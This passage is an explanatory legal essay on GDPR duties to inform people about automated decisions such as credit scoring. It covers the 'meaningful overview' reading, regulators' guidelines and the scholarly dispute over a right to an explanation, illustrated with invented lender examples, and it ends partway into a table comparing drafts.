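# The GDPR's "meaningful overview" of automated decisions and the right to an explanation

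## What does the GDPR require organisations to say about automated decisions?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016, is the European Union's general law on personal data. It binds companies and public bodies, including many outside the EU that sell to people there or monitor their behaviour. A few of its provisions concern decisions that a computer makes about a person and what the responsible organisation must tell them. Since the EU adopted these provisions, lawyers have disagreed about how much they require.

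In a case from Vienna, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract, or the extension of one, that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The facts come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which identifies her only as CK. Her case raises the questions of what someone in her position should be told before such a check and what she can find out after a refusal.

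The EU legislature is working on changes to the GDPR but has not yet amended the provisions on what organisations must say about automated decisions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

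### The basic terms

The data subject is the person whose data an organisation uses, in this case CK. The controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, alone or with others, and must provide the information. A phone operator and a credit agency will normally both be controllers, since each decides for itself why and how it uses a customer's data. When CK complained, the Austrian data protection authority addressed its order to the credit agency.

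Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person. This includes analysing or predicting their work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour or movements. Credit scoring is a typical example.

A solely automated decision is narrower in one way and wider in another. Article 22(1) covers a decision that rests on automated processing alone, without meaningful human involvement, and that has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Recital 71, one of the numbered statements in the law's preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. A bank clerk who weighs a credit score against other evidence is using profiling, but the decision is the clerk's. Conversely, a system that turns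 away every applicant under 18 may decide alone while predicting nothing about anyone. (How much a human has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated is a question with its own case law.)

### Notices that the controller must give unasked

Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires controllers to provide information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" form, using clear and plain language and taking particular care when the reader is a child. Controllers normally provide the information in writing, electronically where appropriate, but a data subject who proves her identity can ask to hear it orally. They may not normally charge for it. Article 12(7) also lets controllers add standardised icons to their notices to give "a meaningful overview of the intended processing", a phrase that scholars later turned into a standard.

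Articles 13, 14 and 15 set out what the information has to contain. Plain language alone isn't enough, because a controller could write clearly and still leave out everything that CK wanted to know.

Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the data subject herself, as an operator does when she fills in an application. The controller must give her the required information when it obtains the data. Most of this information is administrative, such as who the controller is, what it wants the data for and on what legal basis, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and how to complain. Article 13(2)(f) adds the information about automated decisions. The controller need not tell her anything she already knows.

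Article 14 applies when the controller gets the data from a source other than the person concerned, as credit agencies usually do. The controller must then inform the person within "a reasonable period", and within one month at most. The deadline comes sooner if the controller uses the data to contact the person. It also comes sooner if the controller plans to pass the data to another recipient, in which case it must give notice by the time of the first disclosure. An agency that sells assessments to phone operators would therefore often have to inform people before, or just as, its first customer learns anything about them. Article 14(2)(g) sets out what the controller must tell them about automated decisions.

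Article 14 has more exemptions than Article 13. A controller need not give notice if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect the person's interests in another way, such as by publishing the information. It is also exempt where a law expressly provides for it to obtain or disclose the data and adequately protects the person, or where professional secrecy applies.

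### Information on request

Article 15 gives the data subject a right of access. She can ask any controller whether it is processing data about her and, if it is, obtain the data and further information, which under Article 15(1)(h) includes information about automated decisions. She can ask before or after a decision, or when no decision is expected. Under Article 12(3), the controller must respond within one month. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell her about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. If it refuses to act, it must give its reasons within a month and tell her that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

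Under Recital 63, the purpose of this right is to let a person "be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness of the processing". The person should be able to learn the logic involved in "any automatic personal data processing" and, at least where the processing is based on profiling, its consequences. Access should not adversely affect the rights of others, including trade secrets and the copyright in software, but the result of weighing these rights "should not be a refusal to provide all information".

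### One wording in three places

Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) have identical wording on automated decisions. Each requires the controller to provide four things.

- **Existence.** The controller must disclose that it uses automated decision-making, "including profiling", of the kind in Article 22(1) and (4). Article 22(4) concerns decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.
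- **Logic involved.** It owes "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is to say about how the system arrives at a decision.
- **Significance.** It must convey what the processing means for the data subject. For a phone customer, that might be that the score settles whether she gets a contract at all.
- **Envisaged consequences.** It must also set out what is expected to follow, such as a refusal or a demand for a deposit.

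Controllers must provide the last three items "at least in those cases", meaning the solely automated decisions of Article 22. This wording sets a minimum and leaves open whether a controller ever owes the same information about profiling that feeds a human decision. The information about the logic must also be "meaningful", but the GDPR doesn't specify to whom. It could be a customer with no technical training, her lawyer, or an expert who wants to recompute the score.

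The GDPR does not define "logic involved" either. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, advised companies in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) to find simple ways of telling people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it. Companies need not always attempt a complex explanation of the algorithm, it said, or disclose it in full. The lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, who quote this advice in SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018), conclude from it that a controller has to know its own criteria before it can tell anyone else what they are.

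### The restriction in Article 22

Articles 13 to 15 deal with information. Article 22 deals with whether the controller may take the decision in this way at all. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and its second paragraph lifts that protection in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and a controller;
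- EU or national law authorises the decision and itself lays down suitable safeguards;
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

A phone operator would probably try the contract exception, and would have to show that an automated check was necessary. If it succeeded, Article 22(3) would apply. Under that provision, a controller relying on contract or consent must provide safeguards, including "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. CK could then ask a member of staff to review her case and could argue that the assessment was wrong. But Article 22(3) does not expressly entitle her to learn why she failed it, which would make the argument hard to prepare.

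Recital 71 lists the same safeguards as Article 22, which are human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to challenge the decision. As Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021) point out in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, it also adds that controllers should give the person specific information and that she should be able to get "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The recital applies its list "in any case", so it covers automated decisions authorised by law as well as those based on contract or consent.

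Of the provisions described here, only Recital 71 uses the word "explanation". Articles 13, 14 and 15 use "meaningful information", and Article 22 uses neither term. Because a recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty by itself, much of the later argument was about that line.

| Provision | Who acts | When | What the controller owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | Controller, unasked | When it obtains data from the data subject | Existence of automated decision-making, logic involved, significance, envisaged consequences |
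| Article 14(2)(g) | Controller, unasked | Within one month of obtaining data from elsewhere; sooner if it contacts her or discloses the data | The same, in the same words |
| Article 15(1)(h) | Data subject asks, controller answers | At any time; answer normally within one month | The same, in the same words |
| Article 22(3) | Controller sets up safeguards, data subject uses them | No fixed time, though contesting presupposes a decision | At least human intervention, a hearing for her view, and a way to contest |

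Nothing in the table obliges a controller to send reasons along with a refusal. CK would have had to ask.

The Data Protection Directive (European Union, 1995) already let people obtain on request "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing of their data, at least for automated decisions. It did not list the logic among the information that controllers had to disclose unasked. The GDPR added it to the notices that controllers must give, in the same words it uses for the right of access.

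### Why the shared wording is a problem

An operator normally collects an applicant's details before it makes a decision. A notice at that stage can describe how the credit check works, which kinds of data go into it and what may follow from a poor score. The notice will be much the same for every applicant, and it cannot give the reasons for a later refusal.

Suppose the applicant writes to the credit agency a week after the refusal. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved, the same words that governed the notice. If the words mean the same thing here, the agency can send her the general description again with a copy of her data. On another reading, the agency has to tell her how her own data led to her score. She is asking after the decision has been made, and the stated purpose of the right is to let her check that the processing was lawful, which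 a general description would not help her much to do.

Sovrano and colleagues group Article 15 with Articles 13 and 14, as information that people receive before a decision. This fits the wording, since "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. It fits the timing less well, because a data subject can make a request at any time, and someone like CK has most reason to make one after the refusal. The text of the GDPR leaves both readings open, because the same phrase can mean a general notice about a system or the reasons for one person's result.

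## Where does "meaningful overview" come from, and what would satisfy it?

The phrase "meaningful overview" comes from Article 12(7), a provision about icons. It allows controllers to combine the information they owe people under Articles 13 and 14 with "standardised icons", to give "a meaningful overview of the intended processing" that is easy to see, understand and read. Icons on a screen must also be machine-readable. Article 12(8) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, specify what the icons should show and how controllers should provide them. Neither paragraph mentions automated decisions.

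### The icons that the Parliament proposed

The icons began as a remedy for long privacy notices. In March 2013 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee was considering an amendment, reproduced on the tracking website Parltrack, under which controllers would disclose "short icon based information policies" before their detailed ones, so that people could understand and compare policies quickly. The committee's report that November kept this order, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2013). Controllers would first give certain standard particulars, then the other information the law required.

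The Parliament annexed a set of icons to its resolution of 12 March 2014. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, reproduce six of them. Each stood beside a statement, with a column to show whether the controller lived up to it:

- it collects no more personal data than each purpose requires;
- it keeps no more personal data than each purpose requires;
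- it uses the data only for the purposes for which it collected them;
- it does not pass the data to commercial third parties;
- it does not sell or rent out the data;
- it does not keep the data in unencrypted form.

None of the icons concerned profiling or automated decisions. Richter (2017), in the German privacy journal *PinG*, printed them and asked readers what they understood them to mean. Richter thought their meaning wasn't necessarily clear without further explanation, and they had not convinced everyone involved in the negotiations. The legislators dropped the icons and kept the sentence about an overview.

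The Commission appears never to have used its power under Article 12(8), so the EU still seems to have no official set of icons ten years after it adopted the GDPR. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that Italy's data protection authority has approved icons of its own. Rossi and Palmirani write in *What's in an Icon?* that earlier sets did not catch on widely. A patchwork of national sets may not help much. The Article 29 Working Party pointed out in its guidelines on transparency (2018) that icons can only replace long text if people across the EU recognise the same symbols. It wanted extensive research on whether icons work before anyone standardised them.

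### How the phrase became a standard

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote their paper mainly to propose counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different in her data for the result to change. To show that these would give people more than the law already did, they had to work out how much the law required.

They concluded that Articles 12 to 14 call for a meaningful overview of the intended processing rather than a detailed explanation, after a decision, of the system's internal logic. The internal logic is the formula, code, weights or learned parameters that turn inputs into a result.

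Wachter and colleagues treat Article 12(7) as a statement of what Articles 13 and 14 are for. If the notices under those articles are meant to give an overview, the information has to be meaningful to its reader but can stay broad. The word "intended" implies that notice comes before the processing, because a controller can only describe intended processing before it happens. They find the same forward-looking language in "envisaged consequences". They also argue for early notice on practical grounds, because someone who learns of an automated decision only afterwards has lost the chance to withhold consent, or to check beforehand whether the controller had a legal ground for deciding that way.

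Wachter and colleagues infer who the information is meant for from how it is delivered. An icon looks the same to everyone, and so does a privacy statement on a website. Legal commentators had accepted such statements as sufficient notice, and some thought that an email with a link to one would do for data obtained from a third party. A controller that informs people this way is writing for a general audience, such as all users of Twitter (the paper's example). That audience includes people with no technical education, and the controller can't tailor the text to one person's circumstances. Wachter and colleagues also take the rejected icons as evidence of how simple the legislators expected the information to be.

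On this reading, controllers have to disclose fairly little about the "logic involved". The paper cites the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which in 2017 asked controllers to clarify which categories of data go into a profile, where the data come from and why they are relevant. To explain the consequences, a controller could describe how a low credit rating affects a customer's payment options. It would not have to disclose its formula or code.

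The right of access is harder to reconcile with the narrower interpretation, since a person can use it after a decision, when there are reasons to give. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this but say the interpretation still "appears to be correct". Article 15(1)(h) has the same wording as the provisions on notices, and the right of access is, if anything, more restricted, because the controller must also respect trade secrets and other people's privacy. A credit agency could therefore answer someone like CK largely with the generic text it had already published.

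### How much Article 12(7) can support

Icons are optional, and a controller that uses none must still provide everything listed in Articles 13 and 14. The sentence about icons concerns how to present that information, so it is an odd place to look for a limit on what those articles require.

The English sentence is also ambiguous about what gives the overview. It could be the text and icons together, as Wachter and colleagues assume, or the icons alone, with the text supplying the detail. The history supports the second reading. In the 2013 proposals, the short version came before a fuller one and did not replace it. The Working Party took a similar view in its transparency guidelines, which warned controllers not to use icons as a substitute for complying with Articles 13 and 14.

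British legislators later resolved the ambiguity in the same way. In the UK's version of the GDPR, the chapter *Rights of the data subject* allows the regulator to publish icons only if it is satisfied that "the icons give a meaningful overview" of the intended processing. The phrase is a legal test there, but for icons, not for notices. UK law doesn't settle what the EU text means, but it is some evidence that the narrower reading is natural.

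The rejected icons are also weak evidence about the "logic involved", because none of them dealt with it. They suggest how simply the Parliament wanted controllers to describe matters such as storage and resale. The committee's 2013 plan would also have required controllers to inform people about the possible existence of profiling, but none of the six icons covered it. Wachter and colleagues have better evidence from the drafting history in a recital proposed by the Parliament, which referred to "the general logic of the data that are undergoing the processing". But the word "general" was dropped from Recital 63, and its removal could support the opposite conclusion just as easily.

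The word "intended" explains why a notice cannot give reasons for a decision that nobody has taken yet, but it does not rule out disclosing the formula. A credit agency's formula normally exists before a particular customer applies for a phone, so the agency could publish it in advance. The argument for excluding the formula must therefore rest on another ground, such as the duty to write plainly or the protection of trade secrets.

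Article 12(7) also refers only to Articles 13 and 14. Wachter and colleagues therefore have to rely on the shared wording and the Working Party's opinion to extend the overview to access requests. CK relied on Article 15, and the Court of Justice did not base its 2025 judgment in her case on Article 12(7). Scholars have proposed "meaningful overview" as a standard, but the Court has not adopted it as a test.

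The paper is right about the timing of notices, but that doesn't depend on the icons provision, because Article 13 itself requires controllers to provide the information when they obtain the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities and replaced the Working Party in 2018, restated this in September 2026 in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

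### What regulators asked for in practice

For a company drafting a notice, the Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions are more useful than Article 12(7), because they contain examples. In an annex of good practice to the 2018 version, the Working Party suggested what controllers might provide instead of a mathematical explanation:

- the categories of data that they have used or will use;
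- why these categories are pertinent;
- how they build any profile, including the statistics behind it;
- why the profile is relevant to the decision;
- how they use it to decide about the person.

The Working Party wanted the consequences explained with "real, tangible examples" of possible effects. It imagined a motor insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how customers drive. The insurer explains that dangerous driving may raise premiums, and offers an app that compares fictional drivers, one of whom accelerates fast and brakes at the last minute. In another example, a lender that has rejected a loan application sets out the main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it was relevant. The information might include the applicant's answers on the form, any arrears on earlier accounts, and public records of fraud or insolvency.

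The transparency guidelines also advise on where to put this information. For online notices, the Working Party recommended layers, so that readers can go straight to the part they want. The first layer should name the controller, state the purposes, describe people's rights, and cover whatever processing affects people most or might surprise them. A phone operator that lets a computer refuse customers would presumably have to say so in the first layer. The Working Party also allowed for tools that give information tailored to one person's position, so it did not assume that notices must be generic.

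On the right of access, the Working Party largely supported the "meaningful overview" reading. It read Article 15(1)(h) as requiring the controller to explain what the processing is expected to lead to, not to give "an explanation of a particular decision". The person should receive general information, notably the factors in the decision-making process and their weight "on an aggregate level". An agency could satisfy this by telling CK that unpaid debts count for more than the length of her credit history, without telling her what counted against her. However, the Working Party itself added the contrast with a particular decision. Article 15(1)(h) mentions envisaged consequences but does not exclude anything.

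Other passages in the guidelines on automated decisions are hard to reconcile with this. The Working Party advised controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria, then added that the information should be "sufficiently comprehensive for the data subject to understand the reasons for the decision". Wachter and colleagues quote the advice but leave out the added sentence. The Working Party also wrote that a lender relying on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale to the applicant, wherever the score came from. It observed that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis".

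Wachter and colleagues take the references to a rationale as describing how the system works in general. That reading is plausible for a notice to the public, but less so for the lender in the Working Party's example, who has already assessed and rejected a particular person's application. Wachter and colleagues call the guidelines "very ambiguous" in a footnote, which seems fair. Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions in the Article 29 Working Party*, had already found that the draft version brought only partial clarity on a right to an explanation and perhaps added some confusion.

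The EDPB endorsed both sets of guidelines when it took over in May 2018 and appears not to have revised either since, so the contradictory passages remain. Guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the law. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Articles 13 and 22, partly because the company had given insufficient information on profiling.

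### A sample notice for a credit check

A phone operator that followed the Working Party's advice might write a notice like the one below. The details are invented, and the operator would have to provide the rest of the Article 13 information, such as storage periods, elsewhere.

> **How we decide whether to offer you a contract**
>
> A computer decides whether we offer you a monthly contract. Our staff do not check its decision unless you ask them to. The computer uses a credit score that we buy from a credit agency, [name and contact details]. The agency calculates your score from your record of paying bills, any unpaid debts and any entry in the public insolvency register. It uses this information because people with unpaid debts have more often missed later payments. Debts from the past twelve months lower a score the most. If your score is below our minimum, we will refuse the contract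 or ask for a deposit. For example, we usually ask a customer with one recent unpaid bill for a deposit of €100, and refuse a customer with several. If you disagree with a decision, you can write to [address]. A member of staff who can change the decision will consider your case and anything you want to tell us.

The notice discloses that the decision is automated, what data the operator uses, where the data come from, why they are relevant, and how the operator uses the score. The sentence about recent debts gives a rough idea of their weight without revealing a formula. The last paragraph goes further than Wachter and colleagues think Articles 13 and 14 require. They infer that a controller's notice need not mention the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, because those articles refer to Article 22(1) and (4) but not to Article 22(3), which contains these rights. The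 Working Party nevertheless included contact details for a review in its example of the rejected loan.

If CK had read such a notice before applying, she would have known that unpaid debts could lose her the contract. After the refusal, she still couldn't have learned from it whether the agency had a debt on record for her, or whether the record was correct.

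## How does a general overview differ from an explanation of one decision?

The sample notice describes how an operator treats its customers in general, whereas CK wanted to know how the credit agency had reached her own result. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi proposed terms for this difference in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. Other scholars soon relied on these terms, and some criticized them.

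Their classification combines two distinctions. The first is between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A system-level explanation covers how a decision system works in general, including its criteria, its purpose and what usually follows from its output. A decision-level explanation gives the reasons for one result and the individual circumstances behind it. The second distinction is whether a person gets the explanation before the decision (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). The table applies both distinctions to the paper's example, a credit score.

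| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **System-level** | Possible. The lender can describe the types of data it uses, the purpose of the score and its likely effect on interest rates. | Possible. The lender can give the same description again. |
| **Decision-level** | Normally impossible, because there is no result yet to give reasons for. | Possible. The lender can tell the applicant her score, which data it considered in her case and how much they counted. |

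A lender logically cannot explain a specific decision before making it, whatever the law requires. Before anyone applies, the lender can say how it treats applicants who have missed payments, but that describes the system rather than any one decision. Wachter and colleagues allow one exception, where the model is simple or linear and the lender discloses all of it. An applicant can then, in principle, predict her own result and the reasons for it.

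### One refusal explained in five ways

This is an invented example. A lender scores its applicants with a short formula:

> Score = 400 + 2 × income in thousands of euros + 10 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores 450 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, has lived at her address for three years and has missed one payment. Her score is 400 + 60 + 30 − 60 = 430, so the lender refuses her. Its average applicant earns €35,000 and has lived at the same address for six years. One applicant in ten has missed a payment, and none has missed more than one.

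The lender could send her **a general notice**:

> A computer decides on applications. It uses your income, how long you have lived at your address and your payment record. If your score is too low, we will refuse your application.

From this she can learn that the decision is automated and which types of data it uses. She can object if one of them seems irrelevant to a credit check, and she can decide not to apply if she reads the notice in time. But accepted applicants get the same notice, so it doesn't help her argue against the refusal. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), the legal scholars Selbst and Powles warn of an "autonomy placebo", information that only keeps people from feeling they have no control at all. Their example is a bare list of the features a system examines.

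The lender could add **the factors and their typical importance**:

> On average, income adds 70 points to a score and time at the address adds 60. Missed payments take off 6.

These figures are correct, but they would mislead her. She would probably conclude that her income was the problem and that missed payments hardly matter. The average deduction for missed payments is small only because nine applicants in ten have none, whereas hers took 60 points off her score. Selbst and Powles make the same criticism of tests that measure a factor's average importance, which can be informative for a typical person but useless for an outlier. The average applicant here scores 524, so anyone the lender refuses is some way from typical. The figures would be more useful to a regulator or consumer group checking whether the lender's priorities were sensible.

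It could instead give **the reasons for her own result**:

> You scored 430 and needed 450. The main reason is a missed payment in March. You have also lived at your address for less time than our average applicant, and your income is a little lower than average.

The order of the reasons comes from comparing her with the average applicant. She loses 54 more points than average for missed payments, and gains 30 fewer for her time at the address and 10 fewer for her income. She can now look up what happened in March. If she paid on time, correcting the record would raise her score to 490. If she didn't, she can explain why to whoever reviews her case. She still has to trust the lender's ranking, and she can't tell whether the lender treats other people the same way.

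With **the full formula** and the pass mark, she can calculate the score herself and catch any arithmetic mistake. She can also see that one missed payment cancels out €30,000 of income, or six years at an address, and argue that this is disproportionate. Even if she did not know about the missed payment, she could calculate a score of 490, see that she should have passed, and realise that the lender must hold different data about her. The formula would not show why a missed payment deducts 60 points rather than 20. To judge that, she would need the evidence the lender used to set its weights.

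The last possibility is **a counterfactual explanation**. In their paper on the subject, Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and tells that £45,000 would have been enough. The invented lender might write:

> We would have accepted you if your income had been €40,000, if you had lived at your address for five years, or if you had missed no payments.

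Any one of these changes would have been enough. She learns what might get her accepted next time if the lender keeps its formula, and if she has never missed a payment, she knows which record to dispute. She does not learn from the message how much each factor counted. A clean record would have put her 40 points over the pass mark, while either of the other changes would only just have got her to it. The message also leaves out combinations, such as an income of €35,000 with four years at the address. Wachter and colleagues accept that one decision can have many counterfactuals, and suggest choosing among them partly by what the person can change.

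### Does the distinction hold?

The notice and the averages are system-level explanations, while the letter of reasons and the counterfactual are decision-level. The formula is harder to place because it is the same for every applicant and the lender could publish it in advance, yet it gives an applicant her own result when she enters her figures.

The 2017 classification does not handle feature weights well. Wachter and colleagues list them under decision-level explanations, together with "machine-defined case-specific decision rules". Selbst and Powles reply that no such rules exist, because one model with one set of weights decides every case. That is plainly true of the invented lender, which deducts 60 points for a missed payment regardless of the applicant. In a more complicated model, a missed payment might count more against one person than another, so it can make sense to speak of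 its weight in a particular case, even though the rules that produce the difference are still general.

Their main objection is that most machine-learning models are deterministic once built, so the same model always gives the same output for the same data. A complete system-level explanation, they argue, therefore already explains the decision about a person when combined with her data, which she has or can get through an access request. Wachter and colleagues treat this as an exception for simple models, but on this argument it is the general rule.

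The objection also affects the distinction in timing. A lender could explain a result after running the applicant's data through the model but before issuing a decision, and an applicant with the whole model could do the same at home. For an online lender that calculates scores within seconds, there may be little difference between an explanation before the decision and one after it. But when a lender gives its Article 13 notice, a credit agency may not yet have told it about the payment in March.

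In the documents people actually receive, a general overview does differ from an explanation of one decision, because notices don't contain a full account of the system. Selbst and Powles say that neither they nor their opponents think the GDPR requires one. Practice under the 1995 Directive also suggests that people seldom received one. According to Wachter and colleagues, French and British law entitled people to learn the factors behind a decision on request, but not the exact weights. German courts and commentators mostly took a similar view, though one Austrian decision included the weights, subject to trade secrets. If people who made a request did not usually get the weights, a notice to the general public was unlikely to contain them. Nobody can calculate a score of 430 just from knowing that a lender uses income, address and payment record.

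Selbst and Powles doubt that a partial account could tell someone something meaningful about the system but nothing meaningful about her own decision. They say a list of features without weights allows some checking for errors but isn't much of an explanation. The invented case partly supports them. The averages were the most detailed system-level information short of the formula, and they pointed the applicant to the wrong factor. A general statement that would have helped her, such as "one missed payment lowers the score by 60 points", would have come close to giving her the reason for her refusal. But Selbst and Powles's conclusion depends on taking "meaningful" to mean enough for a person to use her rights, which is a claim about the law, not about how types of explanation differ.

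The premise that models are deterministic also holds less often than it once did. In 2017, Selbst and Powles knew of no common systems with random outputs, though they thought such systems might develop. Language models now usually generate words partly at random, so a lender that used one to assess applications might accept an application on one attempt and refuse the same application on the next. The model and the applicant's data would then determine only the probability of a refusal. Selbst and Powles argued that a random draw leaves nothing further to explain. That seems right, although an applicant who learned that chance had decided her case would have a good reason to contest it.

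### When the model is too large to read

The objection is strongest for a formula with three factors, because anyone who can do the sum can also see the reasons. With larger models, someone may be able to do the calculation without seeing the reasons. For their paper on counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The network used only three facts about each student but had 941 weights. Leading networks at the time had more than ten million parameters, which Wachter and colleagues contrast with the roughly seven items that people can hold in working memory.

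Someone who had such a model and her own data could still reproduce her result and show that the lender had misapplied its own system. She would need the version the lender used on the day, since a retrained model may give a different answer. But she would not learn the reason for her result by reading ten million numbers. Selbst and Powles partly allow for this, acknowledging in a footnote that machine-learning systems often can't be explained at either level, and they limit their argument to cases where a system-level explanation is possible.

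When a model is large, explaining one decision can be easier than explaining the whole system. Selbst and Powles criticise the 2017 classification for assuming that it is harder. If the lender uses a network of ten million parameters, it may be unable to give a complete account of the system that any customer could follow. It can still change an applicant's details until the decision changes, which is roughly how one finds a counterfactual.

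### Reasons without the formula

An explanation of one decision is therefore different from disclosure of the internal logic. Neither the invented lender's letter of reasons nor its counterfactual, for example, includes any of the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues observe that writers on the subject usually use "explanation" for an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal state or logic, whereas a counterfactual describes how a decision depended on facts outside the algorithm.

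An explanation of one decision may still reveal some of the formula. If the applicant guesses that the formula is linear, and that €10,000 more income or two more years at her address would each have been just enough to change the decision, she can infer that a year counts as much as €5,000. If the letter had told her that her income added 60 points, she could have worked out the weight for income as well. A few such statements would reveal very little of a model with millions of parameters.

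The reasons for a single decision can expose a serious fault in a model. The law-school data contained a bias against Black students, and the network learned it. Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for five students, showing what would have given each an average predicted grade. Both Black students would have needed a higher exam score and to be white. A student who received that explanation would have grounds to complain of discrimination without seeing any of the network's 941 weights.

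A lender could also disclose how its system works without explaining its decision. Releasing the code and every parameter might let an expert test the system for errors or bias, but could still leave the applicant with no idea why the lender refused her.

German law used to treat a general overview and an explanation of one decision separately. According to Wachter and colleagues, the German data protection act that preceded the GDPR let a person ask for the main reasons for an automated decision that went against her. Commentators thought a short answer was enough, as long as she could understand why she had been unsuccessful. A lender could still keep its scoring formula secret.

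Much of the dispute about the GDPR fails to distinguish a general overview from an explanation of one decision. In the "meaningful overview" reading, the alternative to a general overview is an account of the internal logic. The letter about the missed payment in March is neither. Whether the lender may keep its formula to itself is a separate question from whether it must give the applicant its reasons. Wachter and her co-authors also argue against a duty to give reasons, based on the wording and drafting history of the articles.

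## Why did some scholars say the GDPR contains no right to an explanation?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were replying to a short paper for computer scientists, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016). In June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, Goodman and Flaxman predicted that the law would "effectively create" a right for users to ask for an explanation of a decision that an algorithm had made about them. By early 2017, Wachter and colleagues could cite versions of this claim from a House of Commons committee, a committee of the European Parliament and several news outlets.

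Goodman and Flaxman's 2016 paper is mostly about discrimination and how hard it is to interpret machine-learning models. Its legal argument for a right to an explanation is one paragraph long. They observe that Article 22 requires safeguards, and that Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They then ask what it takes to explain an algorithm's decision, without arguing that this information must include such an explanation. They also don't cite the line in Recital 71 about explanations. They use that recital only when discussing discrimination, and they point out that recitals are not law.

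Goodman and Flaxman argued that an adequate explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. For instance, it should let someone find out whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant, or which features matter most. A system-level explanation could answer both questions, although the paper's abstract describes an explanation of the decision made about the user. In a revised version from 2017, they wrote that the law "may" create the right to an explanation, having first written "will".

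Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR does not let a person demand the reasons for a particular automated decision after the controller has made it. They posted their article in January 2017, more than a year before the GDPR began to apply, so there were no court judgments on it for them to consult. They looked for the right in the safeguards of Article 22, the notification duties and the right of access.

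### The safeguards in Article 22

Recital 71 lists an explanation among its safeguards, but Article 22(3) does not. Wachter and colleagues accept that controllers would have to explain individual decisions if the recital were binding. Much of the argument therefore depends on the legal force of a recital.

These scholars take the rule on recitals from *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), in which the Court of Justice of the European Communities wrote that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". In the 1970s the European Community paid companies to store beef, but normally only if the animals had been slaughtered no more than six days earlier. Some temporary schemes allowed ten days. Casa Fleischhandels, a German meat company, stored some of its beef after the sixth day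 under a 1976 scheme. The scheme's articles did not extend the limit, but its German version had a recital about adapting it. The court held that the six-day limit still applied.

Recital 71 therefore cannot give someone like CK a right on its own. Wachter and colleagues mention one scholar, Ugo Pagallo, who thinks recitals can alter the main rules of a law, but the case law they cite contradicts this view.

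The same judgment allows a court to use a recital in interpreting an article. Wachter and colleagues answer that Article 22(3) needs no interpreting, because its minimum requirements are clear. The three safeguards it lists are clear, but the words "suitable measures" are less so, since the list gives only the minimum that such measures must include. The beef case also differs because Casa's recital would have overridden a six-day limit that was in force, whereas requiring an explanation would contradict nothing in Article 22(3) and would only add to a list that the article leaves open. Wachter and colleagues show that Article 22(3) does not expressly grant the right, but they acknowledge that a future court might interpret "suitable measures" to include an explanation.

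Wachter and colleagues also argue that a right needs an explicit legal basis before anyone can enforce it. They think that fining a company for neglecting a duty that no one had clearly laid down would conflict with the right to a fair trial and the rule of law. This argument has some force, since fines can reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher. But a court can order a company to explain a decision without fining it. The GDPR also contains many duties that are just as vague. For example, nobody had settled in advance what "meaningful information" meant, yet they do not suggest that controllers could ignore the duty to provide it until someone did.

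### How the explanation ended up in a recital

Wachter and colleagues argue that the legislators deliberately left an explanation out of Article 22. They rely on earlier drafts, in which the provision was Article 20 and the recital was number 58. They took the compromise text of the Parliament's civil liberties committee from *COMP Article 20* (2013), and the Council's wording of December 2014 from *EP Council Comparison*, which sets the two institutions' drafts side by side. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, published both documents.

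| Text | Safeguards in the article | Safeguards in the recital |
|---|---|---|
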